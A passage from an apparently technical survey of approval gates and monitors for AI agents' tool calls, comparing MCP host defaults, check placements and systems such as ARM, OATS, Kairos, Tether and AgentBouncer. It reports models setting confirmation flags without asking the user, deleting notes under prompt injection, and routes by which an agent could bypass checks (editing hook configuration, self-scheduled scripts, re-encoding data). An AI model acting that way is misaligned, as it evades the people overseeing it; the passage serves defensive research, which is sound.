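Six of the 11 coding tools prompt the user for approval, compared with one of the 14 other applications, which include Open WebUI, n8n, Dify and LibreChat. Looking only at coding tools would therefore overstate how common approval prompts are in agent software. A few hosts without a general approval step have narrower checks. LobeHub, for example, prompts for blacklisted shell commands and for paths to credential files, but an ordinary delete call to a server the user has added runs without a prompt.

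The SDKs should be judged more leniently, since their makers may reasonably leave approval to the application's author. Seven of the 16 SDKs have a dedicated approval option, which is off by default, five more let the developer insert code before each call, and the other four have neither. But a developer who follows the minimal example in the documentation gets no approval gate with any of the 16. The figure for applications alone, 16 out of 25, describes what users encounter more fairly than the figure for all hosts, 32 out of 41.

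*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) covers a much larger group of 1,723 host applications on GitHub, each with at least ten stars, and uses a language model to classify their code. Of the 1,714 with a clear result, 638 (37.2 per cent) contain a step that blocks a tool call until the user responds. ChatMCP, for example, shows a dialog that the user must answer before the tool runs, while NextChat logs the model's request and passes it straight to the tool. More applications, 77.2 per cent, let the user enable or disable servers or tools in advance. An enabled tool can then run without further approval unless the application also has a blocking step. One in five applications has neither control.

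Majeed and colleagues counted an application if its code contains an approval step, even one that is off by default, so 37.2 per cent is an upper limit on the share of those applications that have the step on by default, barring classification errors. Yao and colleagues found rule-based approval by default in 8 of their 25 applications, or 32 per cent, but they sampled popular projects, so the similarity between the two figures means little. The studies differ on 5ire, a chat application. Majeed and colleagues cite its prompt, which lets the user allow a tool always, never or once, as an example of a blocking step, but Yao and colleagues found no approval step on its default path. The prompt may be optional, or the two teams may have read different versions.

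Other protections are often off by default too. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for ten security mechanisms in 40 coding agent harnesses and confirmed 205 of the 400 possible harness-mechanism pairs. About half of these are opt-in. However, one of the ten mechanisms is auto-approval, which removes prompts, so opt-in is the safer default for it.

### Deleting the old draft

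Source code can mislead a reader, so Yao and colleagues also ran seven hosts against a small server of their own. The server stored a list of notes and had three versions of a tool for deleting them. The first only carried a destructive label. The second asked the user to confirm and refused if the host could not relay the question. The third required a confirmation flag in the call. The researchers asked each host, under its default approval settings, to delete the note titled "old draft". The user wanted the note deleted, so the test was whether a person would get a prompt first.

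Four of the hosts, the OpenAI Agents SDK, LangChain's MCP adapters, the mcp-use SDK and the terminal coding agent opencode, behaved the same way. With the labelled tool, they deleted the note without an approval prompt. The eliciting version of the tool did not run because the hosts had not declared support for elicitation. When the tool required a flag, the model supplied it.

Another SDK, fast-agent, gave the same results for the labelled tool and the flag, but it could relay questions. It displayed the eliciting version's form, and the note stayed in place.

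Crush, which the researchers ran interactively, showed an approval dialog before any call reached the server, and cancelling the dialog prevented the deletion. Codex CLI did the same in an interactive session. In headless mode, Codex CLI refused all three versions because nobody was there to approve.

These outcomes matched the reading of the source code, except that opencode's code included support for elicitation that the tested release did not yet have.

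The tests also showed that a model can set a confirmation flag without a person's approval. On servers that required the flag, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash set it in its first call in 135 of 160 runs, before the server requested it and without consulting the user. In a further test with prompt injection on four SDKs, four of five low-cost models deleted a note the user had not mentioned, doing so in 479 of 960 runs, while the fifth never did.

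### Combining tools with applications

Whether a person sees a destructive call depends on both the host and the server, so Yao and colleagues paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each host. If the host prompts for the tool, a person is in the path. If it doesn't, a server with its own channel to the user, such as an approval web page, can still reach a person. A server that uses elicitation can reach a person only if the host shows the question, and otherwise it refuses or runs the tool, depending on its tier. Any other tool the host doesn't prompt for runs without approval.

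Across the 25 applications, a person is in the path in about 35 per cent of pairs. The host prompts the user in 31.9 per cent, and the server reaches the user through elicitation in 2.0 per cent and through its own channel in 0.9 per cent. The call goes ahead with no approval step in 60.7 per cent, and the server refuses it in 0.4 per cent. Qwen Code's model decides in 3.9 per cent, which the study counts separately from both the approved and the unapproved calls.

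Sixteen of the 25 applications (64 per cent) have no approval step, and confirmation by servers lowers the unapproved share only slightly below that. A server's confirmation covers only its own tools, while a host's prompt applies to every server the user connects. Including the SDKs raises the unapproved share to 74.9 per cent.

The unapproved share therefore depends heavily on which hosts are counted. When Yao and colleagues added seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code, Claude Desktop and Cursor, the share for applications fell from 60.7 to 47.5 per cent. If the seven had no unapproved pairs, the figure would be 60.7 × 25/32, or 47.4 per cent, so practically all of their pairs have some check. However, the researchers classified these products from documentation and could not trace the code.

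These percentages count applications and tools, not actual tool calls. Each application has the same weight regardless of how many users it has, and a tool counts the same however often it is called. If most destructive calls pass through the hosts that prompt, far fewer than 60.7 per cent run unapproved. Changes to the defaults can move the real share either way, since an operator may turn confirmation on and a user may click "always allow". The host figures also cover only ordinary MCP calls in interactive use. Crush prompts in an interactive session but approves everything automatically in a non-interactive run, and a host with no gate for MCP tools may still have one for its built-in shell.

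### What different defaults would change

Yao and colleagues recalculated the shares under three changes to the defaults. The last column below covers tools that their program flagged but that turned out not to be destructive.

| Default, for the 25 applications | Destructive tool runs unapproved | Server refuses | User gets a prompt for a harmless tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| As observed | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
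| Every host relays elicitation | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless the tool's label marks it as safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses without a person's answer | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Universal support for elicitation would achieve little because so few servers send questions. It would help with the database server described earlier, but not with the nine in ten destructive tools that have no confirmation to relay.

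Prompting for every tool without a "read-only" or "non-destructive" label would close most of the gap and match the specification's default, which treats unlabelled tools as destructive. The remaining 5.4 per cent are destructive tools whose servers label them as safe and ask for no confirmation. Including the tools that the program failed to flag raises the figure for all 41 hosts to at least 10.6 per cent. Both figures hold only if servers are honest, because a malicious server could avoid the prompt by mislabelling its tools. Hosts could reduce that risk by skipping the prompt only for tools labelled read-only, or only for servers the user trusts.

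The drawback is more interruptions. The share of harmless tools that trigger a prompt would rise from 32.5 to 82.6 per cent, and people who see that many prompts may stop reading them. These figures cover only harmless tools that the program flagged because they looked dangerous, so they don't predict how often calls in general would trigger a prompt. Better labelling would lower the share, since many of the prompts come from harmless tools that server authors haven't marked as harmless.

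If servers were solely responsible for getting approval, no destructive tool would run unapproved, but most would not run. A server would refuse the call whenever the host could not relay its approval request to the user, which would happen in 71 per cent of pairs with applications and 79.4 per cent of pairs with all 41 hosts. The latter figure includes pairs, 14.4 per cent of the total, in which the user has already approved the call in the host's own prompt but the server refuses it because it cannot detect that approval.

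Yao and colleagues propose that MCP let a host declare that it obtains human approval, so that a server could refuse a call only when no person has been asked. Server authors would then not have to guess whether a host asks for approval. But the declaration would describe the host rather than the individual call, so a server would need more specific information to tell whether the user had just approved the call or had chosen "always allow" months ago.

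## Can a single check inside the agent software cover every route?

A single check inside the agent software can cover every tool call if developers place it where all the calls pass. Many of the places where developers put checks receive only a fraction of the calls. Even a check that covers every call can't cover everything the calls lead to, because a script the agent starts can open files and network connections without making another tool call.

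An approval gate intercepts and holds an action, then gets a decision from the approver. Different pieces of code can do these two jobs. A product with a single, well-built approval service may still run some actions without approval, because the service handles only the requests that reach it.

### Five places to put the check

The harness described earlier has five inbound and six outbound routes, which make 30 pairs. Its dispatcher looks up each tool the model calls by name and runs the code for that tool. If the tool belongs to an MCP server, that code forwards the call to the server, perhaps through a gateway in front of several servers.

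| Place of the check | What it sees | What it misses | Pairs it can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| User interface | Actions in sessions that use that interface | Every other way of driving the agent | 6 of 30 |
| Callback in an SDK | Calls in programs that supply the callback | Other inbound routes, and calls the harness settles earlier | 6 of 30 |
| Tool dispatcher | Every tool call, whoever drives the agent | What a program does once it is running, and code that starts without a tool call | 30 of 30 |
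| Shared approval service | Every request that an interceptor sends to it | Exempt tools, and routes with no interceptor | Depends on the interceptors |
| MCP gateway | Calls to the servers behind it | Built-in tools, the shell, the browser and any server the agent reaches directly | 5 of 30 |

A check in the terminal's code covers only the six pairs that begin at the terminal, though the interface is a natural place for a check because the person is there. A gateway covers the five pairs that end at an MCP server. One pair is in both groups, so a product with both checks covers 6 + 5 − 1 = 10 pairs and leaves 20 unchecked.

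Each program that embeds the agent needs its own approval callback. If the programs share an account, the weakest callback determines how safe that account is. Claude Code also runs the callback last, after steps that may already have approved the call.

The dispatcher is the best single place for the check inside the harness, because every inbound route leads to it. In OpenDev, the dispatcher passes calls to handlers for files, processes and web access, and also handles MCP tools. OpenDev's subagents share the main agent's approval service, but the code that runs each tool still has to call that service.

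Even a check in the dispatcher misses hooks, because the harness runs them without a tool call. It also misses any tool that a developer connects without going through the dispatcher. In 2026, researchers replayed restrictive approval settings and found that the approval gate did not cover some execution routes.

### One approval service for every session

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SemaClaw*, describe an open-source framework for personal agents that has a single approval service, PermissionBridge. An approval takes four steps:

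1. The agent calls a tool that needs consent, and the runtime pauses before running it.
2. The runtime packages the tool's name, its arguments and the reason for the call, and gives the request a unique identifier.
3. PermissionBridge shows the request to the user, either as a message with buttons in their Telegram chat or in a web interface.
4. The user approves, denies or changes the request, and PermissionBridge uses the identifier to return the answer to the right session.

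One instance of PermissionBridge serves all sessions, so several agents can wait for answers at once without mixing them up. An answer through either interface resumes the same paused action, so the interfaces don't need separate checks. Work that one agent passes to another is also covered, because the second agent's requests go to the same service. PermissionBridge also relays questions that the model chooses to ask, but those questions don't serve as an approval check.

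Not every action goes through the service. By default, SemaClaw requires consent for each call to an external tool, a group that includes MCP servers the user has installed, file operations and outbound API calls. Internal tools run without consent because, according to Zhu and colleagues, they stay within the agent's own scope and cannot affect outside systems. That is reasonable for searching the agent's memory, but their list of internal tools also includes outbound message delivery.

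Under Anderson's rule, the tools exempt from approval are part of the gate. Sending a message is an effect, and the risk of exempting a messaging tool from approval depends on whom it can reach. The risk is small if the tool can only post to the user's own chat, but if other people can read the channel, the agent can disclose something to them without approval.

Scheduled work raises a similar problem. SemaClaw has four kinds of scheduled task, and one of them runs a script at a set time, outside the agent runtime and without its permission checks. The paper presents this as an advantage because a fixed script behaves predictably and uses no model calls. That is true as long as a person wrote the script, but the tools for managing scheduled tasks are also internal and need no approval. If they let the agent schedule its own script, the agent could use it to act without going through PermissionBridge.

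### Four architectures in one specification

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) sets out an open specification for systems that intercept an agent's actions before they run. Each system compares an action with the operator's policy and a record of the session so far. It can then allow, refuse, change or postpone the action, or send it to a person.

The specification describes four architectures: a protocol gateway, code built into the agent's runtime through an SDK, a monitor in the operating system's kernel, and a hook provided by the vendor of a hosted agent. Dispatcher checks and SDK callbacks both belong to the second type, code built into the runtime.

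| Architecture | What the operator must control | Resistance to bypass | Knowledge of the session | Can meet the specification alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | The network | High | Limited | Yes |
| SDK | The agent's code | Medium | Full | Yes |
| Kernel monitor | The host machine | Very high | None | No |
| Vendor hook | Only the policy | Depends on the vendor | Depends on the vendor | If the vendor's hooks are good enough |

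These ratings are Errico's judgements about designs and aren't based on measurements. They describe how hard a check is to bypass where it applies, not how many routes it covers. The gateway's "high" rating assumes that the network sends all tool traffic through it. Even then, Errico says the gateway doesn't cover direct web requests, raw database connections, local files or shell commands, and a coding agent spends most of its time on files and shell commands. Some MCP servers, such as SemaClaw's task-dispatch server, are local programs that exchange messages directly with the application that started them, so network rules don't apply to that traffic.

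An SDK check can cover any kind of tool, including shell commands and database drivers. It misses calls that developers forgot to route through it, native code that the program calls directly, and tools added after the integration. Its main advantage is the amount of information available to it. Suppose an agent reads customer records and then emails a partner company. Policy may allow each step even though the two together amount to a leak. An SDK check can compare the email with the user's original request. A gateway receives both calls but not the request, unless the application passes it along at the start of the session. A person approving the email needs the same information.

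The specification fits the SDK architecture poorly in two ways. Errico treats the agent framework as untrusted because it processes text that may contain injected instructions, yet an SDK check runs inside that framework. The specification also forbids any fail-open mode that skips the policy check, but it lets developers configure how the SDK version fails and only recommends failing closed. A developer who wants to conform should leave out the fail-open option.

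Vendor hooks are for hosted services such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, where the customer controls neither the network, the code nor the machine. Before each tool runs, the vendor must send the customer's policy service at least the tool, the operation, its parameters, the user's identity and the session, then wait for a decision. The customer has to trust that the vendor has put the hook on every path, although complete mediation requires establishing that it has. If the vendor offers no hook, Errico's fallback is to put checks on the tools and APIs that the customer owns, which protects only those.

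For a company that runs its own agents, Errico recommends an SDK check as the main layer, a gateway for protocol-based tools and a kernel monitor as a backstop. If the company also uses hosted agents, one policy engine would serve all the layers. So even this specification centralises only the decision and places interceptors at several points.

### A proxy that has to be the only path

Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, makes a stronger claim for a single gateway, the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM). ARM is an MCP proxy, so the agent connects to it instead of to the tool servers. It checks each call against four layers of rules, any of which can block it. The first layer blocks actions such as access to credential files, the second traces where the call's data came from, the third derives limits from the tool's own description, and the fourth applies the operator's rules. ARM allows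 or refuses calls without involving a person, but an approval gate in the same position would cover the same calls.

Chinaei claims that ARM has all three of Anderson's properties. It mediates completely because it is the only proxy between the agent and the tool server. It is tamperproof because it runs in a separate process from the model, and it is verifiable because its four layers follow fixed rules that people can test one at a time. The enforcement code is about 910 lines of Python.

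The first claim follows from ARM's assumptions. In its threat model, the agent interacts with the outside world only through tool calls, and in its deployment model, all of those calls go through the proxy. Chinaei later concedes that complete mediation depends on correct deployment and calls this "an operational assumption, not a property that code alone can guarantee."

Two companies could therefore install identical copies of ARM and get different results. One runs a customer-service agent whose only tools are on MCP servers that accept connections from the proxy alone, so every tool call passes through ARM. The other runs a coding agent that sends its MCP calls through the proxy but also has its own shell, so only a small part of what it does passes through ARM. To find out which case applies, a company would have to examine the network rules, the agent's built-in tools and the places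 where it can find credentials, because ARM's code doesn't contain that information. Those settings are therefore part of the trusted computing base, but the 910 lines don't include them.

For agents that do not use MCP, Chinaei proposes that developers call ARM's evaluation function before each tool runs. The check then works only where a developer has added the call. In Errico's terms, this changes it from a gateway, which has high resistance, to an SDK check, which has medium resistance.

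The tests of ARM compare two versions of its data-tracing layer on three constructed scenarios. The fuller version blocks all three, while the simpler one misses them. These results are evidence about how well ARM decides on the calls it receives, but the tests don't check whether calls could bypass it.

In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) are more cautious about their own monitor, the Open Agent Trust System (OATS). The agent software runs OATS as a hook before each tool call. OATS sorts the proposed command into one of 33 classes by consequence, such as credential access or deployment, then looks up whether the agent may perform that class of action on that resource without review. They write that OATS meets Anderson's first criterion, partly meets the second, and meets the third only through a matcher that reads the surface form of a command.

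Their claim to meet the first criterion also depends on an assumption, stated in the same passage. An agent with a shell could edit the configuration that installs the hook, or use a tool by a path the hook does not cover, and they assume it does neither. "Always invoked" then means "invoked on every call that goes through the hook", much as ARM's claim covers every call that goes through the proxy.

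The hook worked well within those limits. Taneja and Weber gave a live agent 53 published skills whose instructions included a high-risk action, even though a registry had cleared them. The agent tried such an action with 23 of the skills, and OATS held or blocked it each time (95% interval 85% to 100%). The result supports putting a check in front of each tool call, but it came from one model in one container and cannot show what happens on a route without the hook.

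Speed is not a good reason to exempt routes from a check. ARM's full evaluation took less than a millisecond in its three scenarios. OATS added a median of 67.6 milliseconds to each call, nearly all of it spent starting a new process. Chinaei estimates that one call to a language model takes between 100 milliseconds and several seconds. The main burden of an approval gate is the time it takes from a person, and not every check needs a person.

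### Approval attached to a capability

All of these designs need someone to know the routes. Attaching the approval rule to what an action can do reduces the need for that knowledge. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) gives the example of an office assistant whose policy requires approval before it emails anyone outside the company. When the assistant adds an outside participant to a meeting, the calendar sends that person an invitation with the meeting's details without anyone's approval, because the rule covers only email.

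Tallam's remedy is to require approval for any action that needs a capability called "transmit-external". The gate works out which capabilities each proposed action needs. An email to an outside address and a meeting with an outside participant both need this capability, so both go to the user for approval. The rule also covers any tool added later that can send information out, provided someone records that the tool needs the capability.

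That record is also a list, but it is shorter and easier to maintain than the one it replaces, because developers classify each kind of action once, whichever inbound route leads to it. The classification must consider arguments as well as tool names, since a calendar tool, for example, sends nothing outside when it schedules a meeting among colleagues. To be safe, the gate must also assume by default that an unclassified tool needs every restricted capability.

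Classification is hardest for the shell, where a short line of text can do almost anything. OATS has 33 classes that do much the same job as capabilities. Taneja and Weber tested it on 59 rewritten commands, each with the same effect as a command whose class was undisputed. OATS assigned a severe enough class to 75 per cent of them, or 52 per cent when each rewriting technique counts equally. A command that matches no specific class falls into a general shell class, which still needs approval until the agent has a record of clean runs. After that, a dangerous command in the wrong class could run without review. Attaching approval to capabilities works much better for structured tools, such as a calendar, than for free-form commands.

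The calendar example is an argument about a design, and the replays Tallam describes do not include it. Tallam built a prototype of the policy engine and replayed some of the paper's threats through it, including a confidential read followed by an external message. The prototype simulates the agent and the systems that would enforce the engine's decisions. It shows that the engine can apply its rules in about 5 to 15 microseconds per decision, but not whether a real office suite would report every action that sends data outside.

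The full architecture places the policy engine at seven points in the agent's loop, from forming a plan to sealing the audit record. Tallam acknowledges that every agent runtime exposes the tool call, but few expose the planning step. Capability-based approval can still work with a check at the tool call alone, since the tool and its arguments are known by then.

Credentials can enforce the capability rule even on routes that nobody listed. In Tallam's design, the company's identity system issues short-lived credentials that carry only the capabilities the agent currently has. Errico likewise suggests creating a narrow credential for each action. If the mail server accepts only credentials that the gate issues after approval, an attempt to send mail by an unlisted route fails because the agent has no such credential. This protects services that require a credential, but it doesn't protect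 local files that the agent's process can already open, and it fails if the agent can find a broader credential elsewhere on the machine.

AC4A, an access-control framework for agents, uses one permission model for both API calls and browser actions. An agent can often reach the same calendar through an API or a website, so with separate models, a user might forbid changes through the API and forget the website. A shared model lets one decision apply to both, as long as the software can translate a click into the resource and operation behind it. Christodorescu and colleagues identified this translation as the difficulty for browser agents.

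### Fewer tools

Developers can also shorten the list of routes by taking tools away. A removed outbound route needs no check and produces no prompts. In the 30-pair harness, removing the shell and the browser leaves 5 × 4 = 20 pairs.

OpenDev does this through the tool schema, the list of tools that the harness gives the model. While the agent is planning, the schema contains only read-only tools. Each subagent has its own list of permitted tools, and Bui writes that its schema never includes any others. If a subagent is defined without a list, the harness gives it a fixed set of safe tools, which is a fail-safe default. The main agent has no such filter in normal operation. The harness can rebuild the schema when someone adds an MCP server or a skill, so an agent without a list of permitted tools may gain new routes during a session.

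Leaving a tool out of the schema makes the model unlikely to call it, but the dispatcher should also refuse the call, because that refusal holds regardless of what the model writes. OpenDev's subagents share one registry that contains all the tools, and a model can write the name of a tool it was never shown.

An agent can also lose tools partway through a task. In Tallam's design, an agent that reads a confidential document loses the capability to send anything outside for the rest of the session. It can still summarise the document and draft a message. This is one of the cases the prototype replayed, and the engine withdrew the capability as intended. The drawback is that a legitimate external message has to wait for another session or for someone with the authority to send it.

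Removing tools works only if it covers every tool with the same effect. An agent without a mail tool can still send data out if it has a shell. The email-summary agent doesn't need a shell, but a coding agent usually does, because it has to run the programs it writes. A check inside the harness can hold the command that starts a program for approval, but it can't hold each thing the program then does.

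## Does a check at the operating-system boundary cover what the agent software misses?

A check at the operating-system boundary covers most of what a check inside the harness misses, including what a script does after it starts. However, it has less information about what each operation means, and it can't track an operation's effects inside a remote service.

Programs can normally reach the disk or the network only through system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system, such as "open this file" or "connect to this address". Suppose the email-summary agent could send its summary out with a built-in upload tool, a shell command or a Python script it wrote earlier. The harness would receive three different tool calls, and the last would contain only the name of a script. The kernel would receive nearly the same sequence of requests each time, to open the summary,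 read it, connect to a server and send the bytes. A check on that sequence works the same way whichever tool the model picks, and whether a person, a scheduler or another program started the run.

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Git commit inside a script that the agent wrote earlier. A harness that requires tests before every commit looks for the commit in the tool call and doesn't find it. The agent software's own log may also omit operations by generated scripts, compiled programs and child processes, according to *Agent-Warden* (2026), which describes a system for recording file and process events in the kernel.

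How much a boundary check covers depends on what runs inside the boundary. Three systems from 2026 draw it in different places.

| System | What runs inside the boundary | What the check decides on | When it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kairos | The whole agent, including its harness | File operations and network requests that leave a virtual machine | On arrival, or later while it holds the effect |
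| Tether | One command at a time | Actions inferred from the command's system calls | After the command has run on a disposable copy |
| AgentBouncer | The container where the tools run | System calls and network requests | Before each one takes effect |

Kairos's boundary encloses the whole harness, including hooks, which a check in the dispatcher misses. Tether and AgentBouncer cover only the commands and tools that the harness runs inside their boundaries.

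### Kairos

In *KAIROS*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) run an unmodified coding agent in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Three channels connect the microVM to the outside: one to the user's working directory, one to the network, and a terminal that carries the task in and the agent's reply out.

The monitor runs on the host machine, outside the agent's reach. It keeps the working directory read-only and puts the agent's changes in a separate layer. The agent sees the two combined, so any file it edits shows the edits. A firewall sends all network traffic through a proxy that decrypts it, so the monitor can read the address and contents of each request.

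The monitor applies the operator's policy to each effect in this order:

1. If a rule forbids the effect, it refuses.
2. If the values that steer the effect come from trusted sources, and its data may go to that destination, it releases the effect.
3. Otherwise it defers the decision.

The steering values include the recipient of a message and the command to run. For example, the monitor releases a request that sends only public data to an address named in the user's task, but defers the same request if the address came from an email.

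The monitor can't follow a value through the model, so it compares text. It treats a steering value as trusted if the value matches something the agent received from a trusted source, ignoring capitalization and spaces. For confidential data, it searches the outgoing effect for words from sensitive files. An agent can defeat this comparison by deliberately re-encoding data, a case Hempel and colleagues exclude when they evaluate the monitor's decisions.

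### Holding an effect until it would become irreversible

A gate that can only allow or refuse must decide as soon as the agent proposes an action, which may be too early to tell whether the action is harmful. In Kairos's main example, the agent reads a web guide with instructions to install a Git hook, a script that Git runs before each commit. Many projects use such hooks, so refusing them all would block ordinary work. The monitor defers the decision, and the agent carries on with the hook installed in a staged copy of the user's files. When the agent commits, the hook tries to send the user's private key to a stranger, and the policy blocks that request. The monitor now has evidence that the hook is harmful and can discard it before it reaches the user's real files.

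How Kairos holds an effect depends on what the effect does:

| Effect | What the monitor does while it waits | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Writing or deleting a file | Keeps the change in the separate layer | A view in which the change has happened |
| A request that changes something on a server | Keeps the request at the proxy | A stand-in reply |
| A request that fetches content | Gets a decision before sending | The real reply, or a refusal |

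The monitor has to settle fetch requests immediately because the agent can't continue without the content. It must also settle a held effect before anything based on the stand-in reply leaves the machine. If it refuses a held effect, it discards the staged changes and notifies the agent. The monitor can't erase the stand-in reply from the model's context, so without that notice the agent might go on as if the request had succeeded.

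Other designs also treat local changes and external effects differently. *Cordon* (2026) groups an agent's actions into transactions. It rolls back local changes but holds messages and network requests, because they may be impossible to undo once sent. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system that saves a file's state before a destructive change. The system cannot guarantee that it can reverse an external action, so the paper recommends human approval for irreversible ones.

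Holding effects could make human approval less disruptive. If a request waited overnight for an answer, the agent could keep working on staged files, and the approver would later see what the action led to. But Kairos's prototype can have only one group of held effects open at a time, so certain later effects force a decision on the earlier ones. A person would therefore sometimes have to answer before the agent could continue.

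### What Kairos guarantees

Kairos makes three guarantees about confinement:

1. Every effect that leaves the virtual machine passes the monitor.
2. No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
3. An effect that the monitor refuses never becomes visible outside.

These guarantees hold even if the agent is hostile or the monitor makes bad decisions. They rest on the assumptions that the three channels are the only ways out, that the model provider does not collude with an attacker, and that the host and the monitor work correctly.

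Like Chinaei's proxy, Kairos relies on the assumption that it is the only path. This is easier to check for Kairos because an operator can inspect the few connections of one virtual machine instead of listing every tool, plugin and script. In the graph from the first section, the file and network channels form the cut.

The guarantees don't ensure that the monitor releases the right effects. For deferred effects, that depends on what Hempel and colleagues call the decision oracle, which can be a model, a person or another policy engine. The oracle receives the user's task, the policy, the held effects, the origin of their values and the events that led to them. It can release or refuse what the policy deferred, but it can't override a refusal. In the prototype the oracle is a model, and the monitor refuses the effects if the model's answer is missing or unreadable.

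The monitor describes a value's origin to the oracle plainly, for example as a named file rather than the user's message. Hempel and colleagues avoid the label "untrusted" because a language model takes it as a verdict. A human approver would probably also find the plain description more useful.

### How well Kairos decides

Hempel and colleagues tested these decisions on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 629 prompt injection cases in simulated applications. The table shows their results with GPT-4.1 as both agent and oracle. For comparison, it includes Progent, which enforces a model-written policy on tool calls, and CaMeL, which generates a program from the user's task and runs it under rules about where data may flow.

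| Defence | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |
| Kairos, refusing all deferred effects | No measurable difference from Kairos | 42.7% | 34.7% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |

The difference between 85.1 and 82.7 per cent is only about two tasks, and the researchers ran each configuration once, so it doesn't show that Kairos improves ordinary work. The strict setting, which refused everything the policy could not approve, halved the number of completed tasks without measurably improving security. In harmless runs, the policy released 83 per cent of effects by itself, and the oracle refused only one of the effects it received.

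Kairos had more trouble with open-ended tasks. On AgentDyn, where the agent has to keep planning as it finds new information, the attack success rate fell from 37.8 to 1.7 per cent. But the agent completed only 37.1 per cent of tasks under attack, compared with 55.5 per cent without a defence. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90 per cent of their success rate, and those that continued past two or more kept 62 per cent. On a third benchmark, when an attacker adapted its injections to the defence, 8.8 per cent of them succeeded, compared with 52.4 per cent against an undefended agent.

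None of these benchmark runs used the microVM. The benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so the researchers wrote an adapter that turned each simulated tool call into an event for the monitor. The policy also specified which argument of each tool named the destination, which a monitor of raw file operations would have to infer. The results are good evidence for the method of deferring and deciding, but the runs didn't test coverage at the boundary or decisions based only on what crosses it. Every run was automatic, so the results also don't show how a person would perform as the oracle.

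In measurements of the real file channel and proxy, mediation added about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 milliseconds per request, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to respond.

### Tether

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) translates system calls into 11 abstract actions, such as reading, copying, deleting and uploading. It runs each command on a disposable layer over the file system, records the command's system calls and holds its network requests at a proxy. The command's changes are kept only if the policy allows every action Tether infers. The file isolation builds on *try*, a tool for controlling the effects of opaque programs that Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues describe in *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try*.

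In Tether's main example, a company lets an agent read its server inventory but not send it outside the company. The agent uploads a harmless status report, copies the inventory over the report, and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second because the "sensitive" label followed the inventory into the report file. A check that examines only the command text can't distinguish the two uploads.

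The researchers replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs within its scope and 74 of 1,590 harmless ones, or 4.7 per cent. On the same runs, the model reviewer from Claude Code's auto mode caught 91.6 per cent of the harmful runs and blocked 9.7 per cent of the harmless ones. When the researchers gave it Tether's policy in writing, it blocked fewer harmless runs (3.5 per cent) but caught fewer harmful ones (89.2 per cent). It did not detect attacks hidden inside scripts.

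The perfect score covers only runs in which every action happened in the foreground and fitted one of Tether's 11 types. The researchers also refined the policy by testing it on benchmark runs, so it may do worse on new tasks. They estimate that 28.2 per cent of runs in one benchmark and 22.1 per cent in the other need a judgment about content that no formal monitor can make. For example, an agent that puts harmful code in a file it is allowed to edit breaks no rule about where data may go. Tether's machine-checked proofs cover how the policy treats abstract actions, but not the translation of system calls into those actions.

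Seventeen of the 74 false alarms came from commands such as a search through every file in a folder. Such a search opens the secret files, even if nothing from them appears in its output. Tether records that the program read them and must treat the agent as having their contents.

### AgentBouncer

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) uses a model to judge system calls that fixed rules don't settle. The kernel pauses calls that open files, start programs, use the network or manage processes until AgentBouncer allows or denies them. AgentBouncer first looks for an earlier decision on the same request, then checks a preset profile of 60 permissions, and then looks for a permission that the model has extended to a whole folder. If none applies, the model considers whether the access is necessary for the task and whether it is safe. It receives the user's task, the current tool call and the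 agent's stated reason for that call.

These shortcuts are essential because each coding task produced an average of 28,167 decisions. The profile settled 96.69 per cent of them and remembered decisions settled another 3.28 per cent, which left an average of 7.8 per task for the model. Joos and Pradel calculate that sending every request to the model would take 25.5 hours per task. A person who needed five seconds for each request would take 39 hours. Even 7.8 prompts would be a lot for a person to answer during a task that the unsupervised agent finishes in about a minute.

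Joos and Pradel tested the system on 340 attacks, including harmful code hidden in tools and repositories. It reduced the attack success rate from 99.41 to 10.59 per cent. When not under attack, the supervised agent solved 72.94 per cent of its tasks, about the same as the unsupervised agent (71.47 per cent), but took 108 seconds instead of 60. When they removed the model and denied everything outside the profile, no attack succeeded, but the agent solved only 8.24 per cent of its tasks. As with Kairos, the security came from strict rules, and the agent was usable because a small number of cases were left to judgment.

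A denial at this level can be narrow. If a tool checks a patch and also tries to delete a system file, AgentBouncer can block the deletion and let the rest of the tool run. In runs without an attack, it wrongly denied at least one request during 3.42 per cent of harmless tool calls, but only 0.25 per cent of all harmless calls failed because of a denial.

Most of the successful attacks involved steps that did not look clearly harmful on their own. In one category, the model received the name of the file a program tried to change but not the new text, and 5 of 20 attacks succeeded. Two of the 36 successful attacks got through because of remembered decisions, the kind of shortcut Saltzer and Schroeder warned about. AgentBouncer also decides each request immediately, so it can't wait for later evidence as Kairos can.

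### The cost in meaning

A check placed lower in the system covers more routes but has less information about what an action means. Hempel and colleagues call this loss of information at the boundary a "semantic gap". The gap matters most when the approver is a person, because they need a question they can understand.

When an agent commits a change to one file, `src/billing/tax.py`, in a Git repository, the tool dispatcher receives one line of text. Git then stores a new listing for each of the three folder levels and a record of the commit, writing each to a temporary file and renaming it. It also replaces its index, updates the branch, saves the commit message and adds to two logs. The commit takes about two dozen operations that create, write, rename or delete files, plus many more that read settings and existing files.

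| Level of the check | What the approver could be shown | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | Run `git commit -m "Fix rounding"` | Anything else that runs, such as a hook |
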